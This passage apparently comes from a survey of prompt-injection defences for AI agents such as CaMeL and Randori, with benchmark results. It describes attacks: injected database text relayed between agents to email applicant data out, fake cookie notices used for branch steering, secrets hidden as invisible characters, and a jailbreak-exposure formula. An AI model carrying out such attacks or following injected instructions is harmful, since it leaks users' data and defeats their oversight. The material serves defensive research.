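In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL in AgentDojo's simulated bank with and without the policies. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also tracks provenance. The harmless-task rates come from 16 tasks, each run three times.

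| System | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks, of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

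The completion rates have margins of error of about 20 percentage points or more, but the policies clearly made many tasks impossible. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. The policies stopped the few attacks that still succeeded, but they lowered the completion rate by about 30 points. On this benchmark, the added protection seems too small to justify that loss, but the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on tasks whose plans already include the action he wants.

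Planning before reading can itself reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. With the policies off, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, whereas CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the plan continued anyway. Stronger models probably lose less because they write programs that cover more of these cases.

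*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, the rival design the paper introduces, completed 59. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task on GPT-4o, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

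The difficulty grows when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner cannot predict what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write fallbacks for many possible situations. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, versus 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

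These branches give attackers a new opening. A plan for browsing usually has a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement and get the agent to click it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker uses false information to choose which of the plan's existing steps the agent takes, as in the data injection attacks on browser agents. A policy is little help because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site.

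### Where provenance runs out

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. To allow such tasks, Randori lets the planner approve some untrusted values in advance, and here the planner had approved the file's contents. Without that permission, Randori blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from paying a genuine bill. Garby and colleagues note that the same case was one of only two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, where the researchers had excluded it from the threats they meant to stop.

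A related task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's planning model sometimes wrote a program that could translate instructions in the file into calls to any of its tools. Instructions and data were still formally separate, but the program let the file's author use every tool. The recruiter who asks her assistant to follow a hiring brief creates the same problem. Someone has to decide how much authority the brief should have before software can enforce that limit.

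Other failures come from gaps in the software. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes the variable, but not if the step leaves it unchanged. A program can therefore reveal whether an account balance is above a threshold by leaving a variable unchanged and then acting on its value. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that closes this gap, and used the proof checker Lean to verify its guarantees. Those guarantees still depend on developers labelling sources correctly and placing checks on sensitive tools.

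A bigger gap appears when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as data. It then included the summary, which contained the injected order, in a plain-language request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step to email the details out. All three agents had followed CaMeL's rules, but the injected order was no longer treated as data once it passed to the messaging agent.

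The solution was to give each request between agents two fields, one for instructions and one for data, and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and never with the two fields. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so these fixed attacks were too weak to show how much protection the designs add for the strongest models.

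### Asking a person

When software cannot decide whether an action is safe, most designs ask the user. This can fail because users get tired of being asked. Suppose an agent asks for 50 approvals a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user would see a malicious request about once every 200 days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged.

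The evidence for approval fatigue in agents consists mostly of such comparisons, and the amount of fatigue probably varies a great deal between products. Developers seem to be moving away from frequent approvals anyway. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which asks the user less often, the default in Claude Code on several plans.

An attentive user may also lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that most people don't understand computer commands and that an attacker can choose ones that look harmless. An attacker can hide a stolen secret in an outgoing email as invisible characters. Reviewing an email is much harder on a voice assistant than on a desktop computer. In the false-data attacks on Claude in Chrome, the approval request did not show which button the agent was about to press.

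Approval works better when software asks rarely and shows the fact the user needs to decide. CaMeL can do this because it can identify which value caused the problem. The assistant could show the full email address, explain that it came from a message by an unknown sender, and ask whether it belongs to Bob, instead of asking only whether to send the email. The user still has to know Bob's address or find it some other way.

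Software can also make sure a plan includes the approvals it needs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take, and checks the map against the organisation's rules before any tool runs. A rule might require an agent to get the incident team's approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path omits the approval, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. The check treats loops approximately, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

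Meta hopes to hand some approvals to other AI systems, because asking a person is disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background. An AI overseer does not get tired, but if it reads the attacker's text, that text may fool it too.

### A user who asks for harm

All these designs limit what people, including users, can do beyond their authority. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a booking assistant for a friend's reservations, supposedly to plan a surprise party. If the assistant's database connection returns only the customer's own bookings, the assistant cannot reveal the friend's, whatever story the customer tells.

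Defences such as CaMeL and the Rule of Two do nothing when the harm lies in an answer that the user is allowed to request. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, CaMeL would treat the request as a trusted instruction and plan from it. No untrusted text is involved, no value has the wrong label, and the answer goes to the person who asked for it. A chatbot with no private data and no tools satisfies the Rule of Two and can still provide the instructions. Meta states that the rule does not address help given to attackers. Bhattarai and Vu, who argue that only enforcement outside the model can secure an agent's permissions, accept that a user authorised to send email can still send harmful email.

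Limiting an agent's tools gives partial protection when a user wants it to take harmful actions. A provider can stop a coding agent from contacting outside computers, which prevents it from attacking them directly. But if the agent writes an attack program, the user can copy the program and run it elsewhere.

To prevent harmful answers, the provider has to rely on refusal training and filters, and on measures that reduce the damage when these fail. It can restrict the model's most dangerous capabilities to verified users, monitor what accounts ask for over time, and repair weaknesses quickly once someone finds them.

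The value of quick repair depends on how long a new jailbreak takes to find. If an attacker needs s hours to find one and the provider blocks it r hours later, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

r / (s + r).

Suppose s, the time an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak, is seven hours, about how long a government expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one recent model. If the provider takes a week to block each jailbreak, the attacker has a working one 96% of the time. If the provider takes an hour, that falls to 12.5%. The provider can respond that fast only if its monitoring detects the jailbreak, and only for models that it runs itself. An attacker who needs only one answer may still have enough time, and the provider cannot take the answer back.
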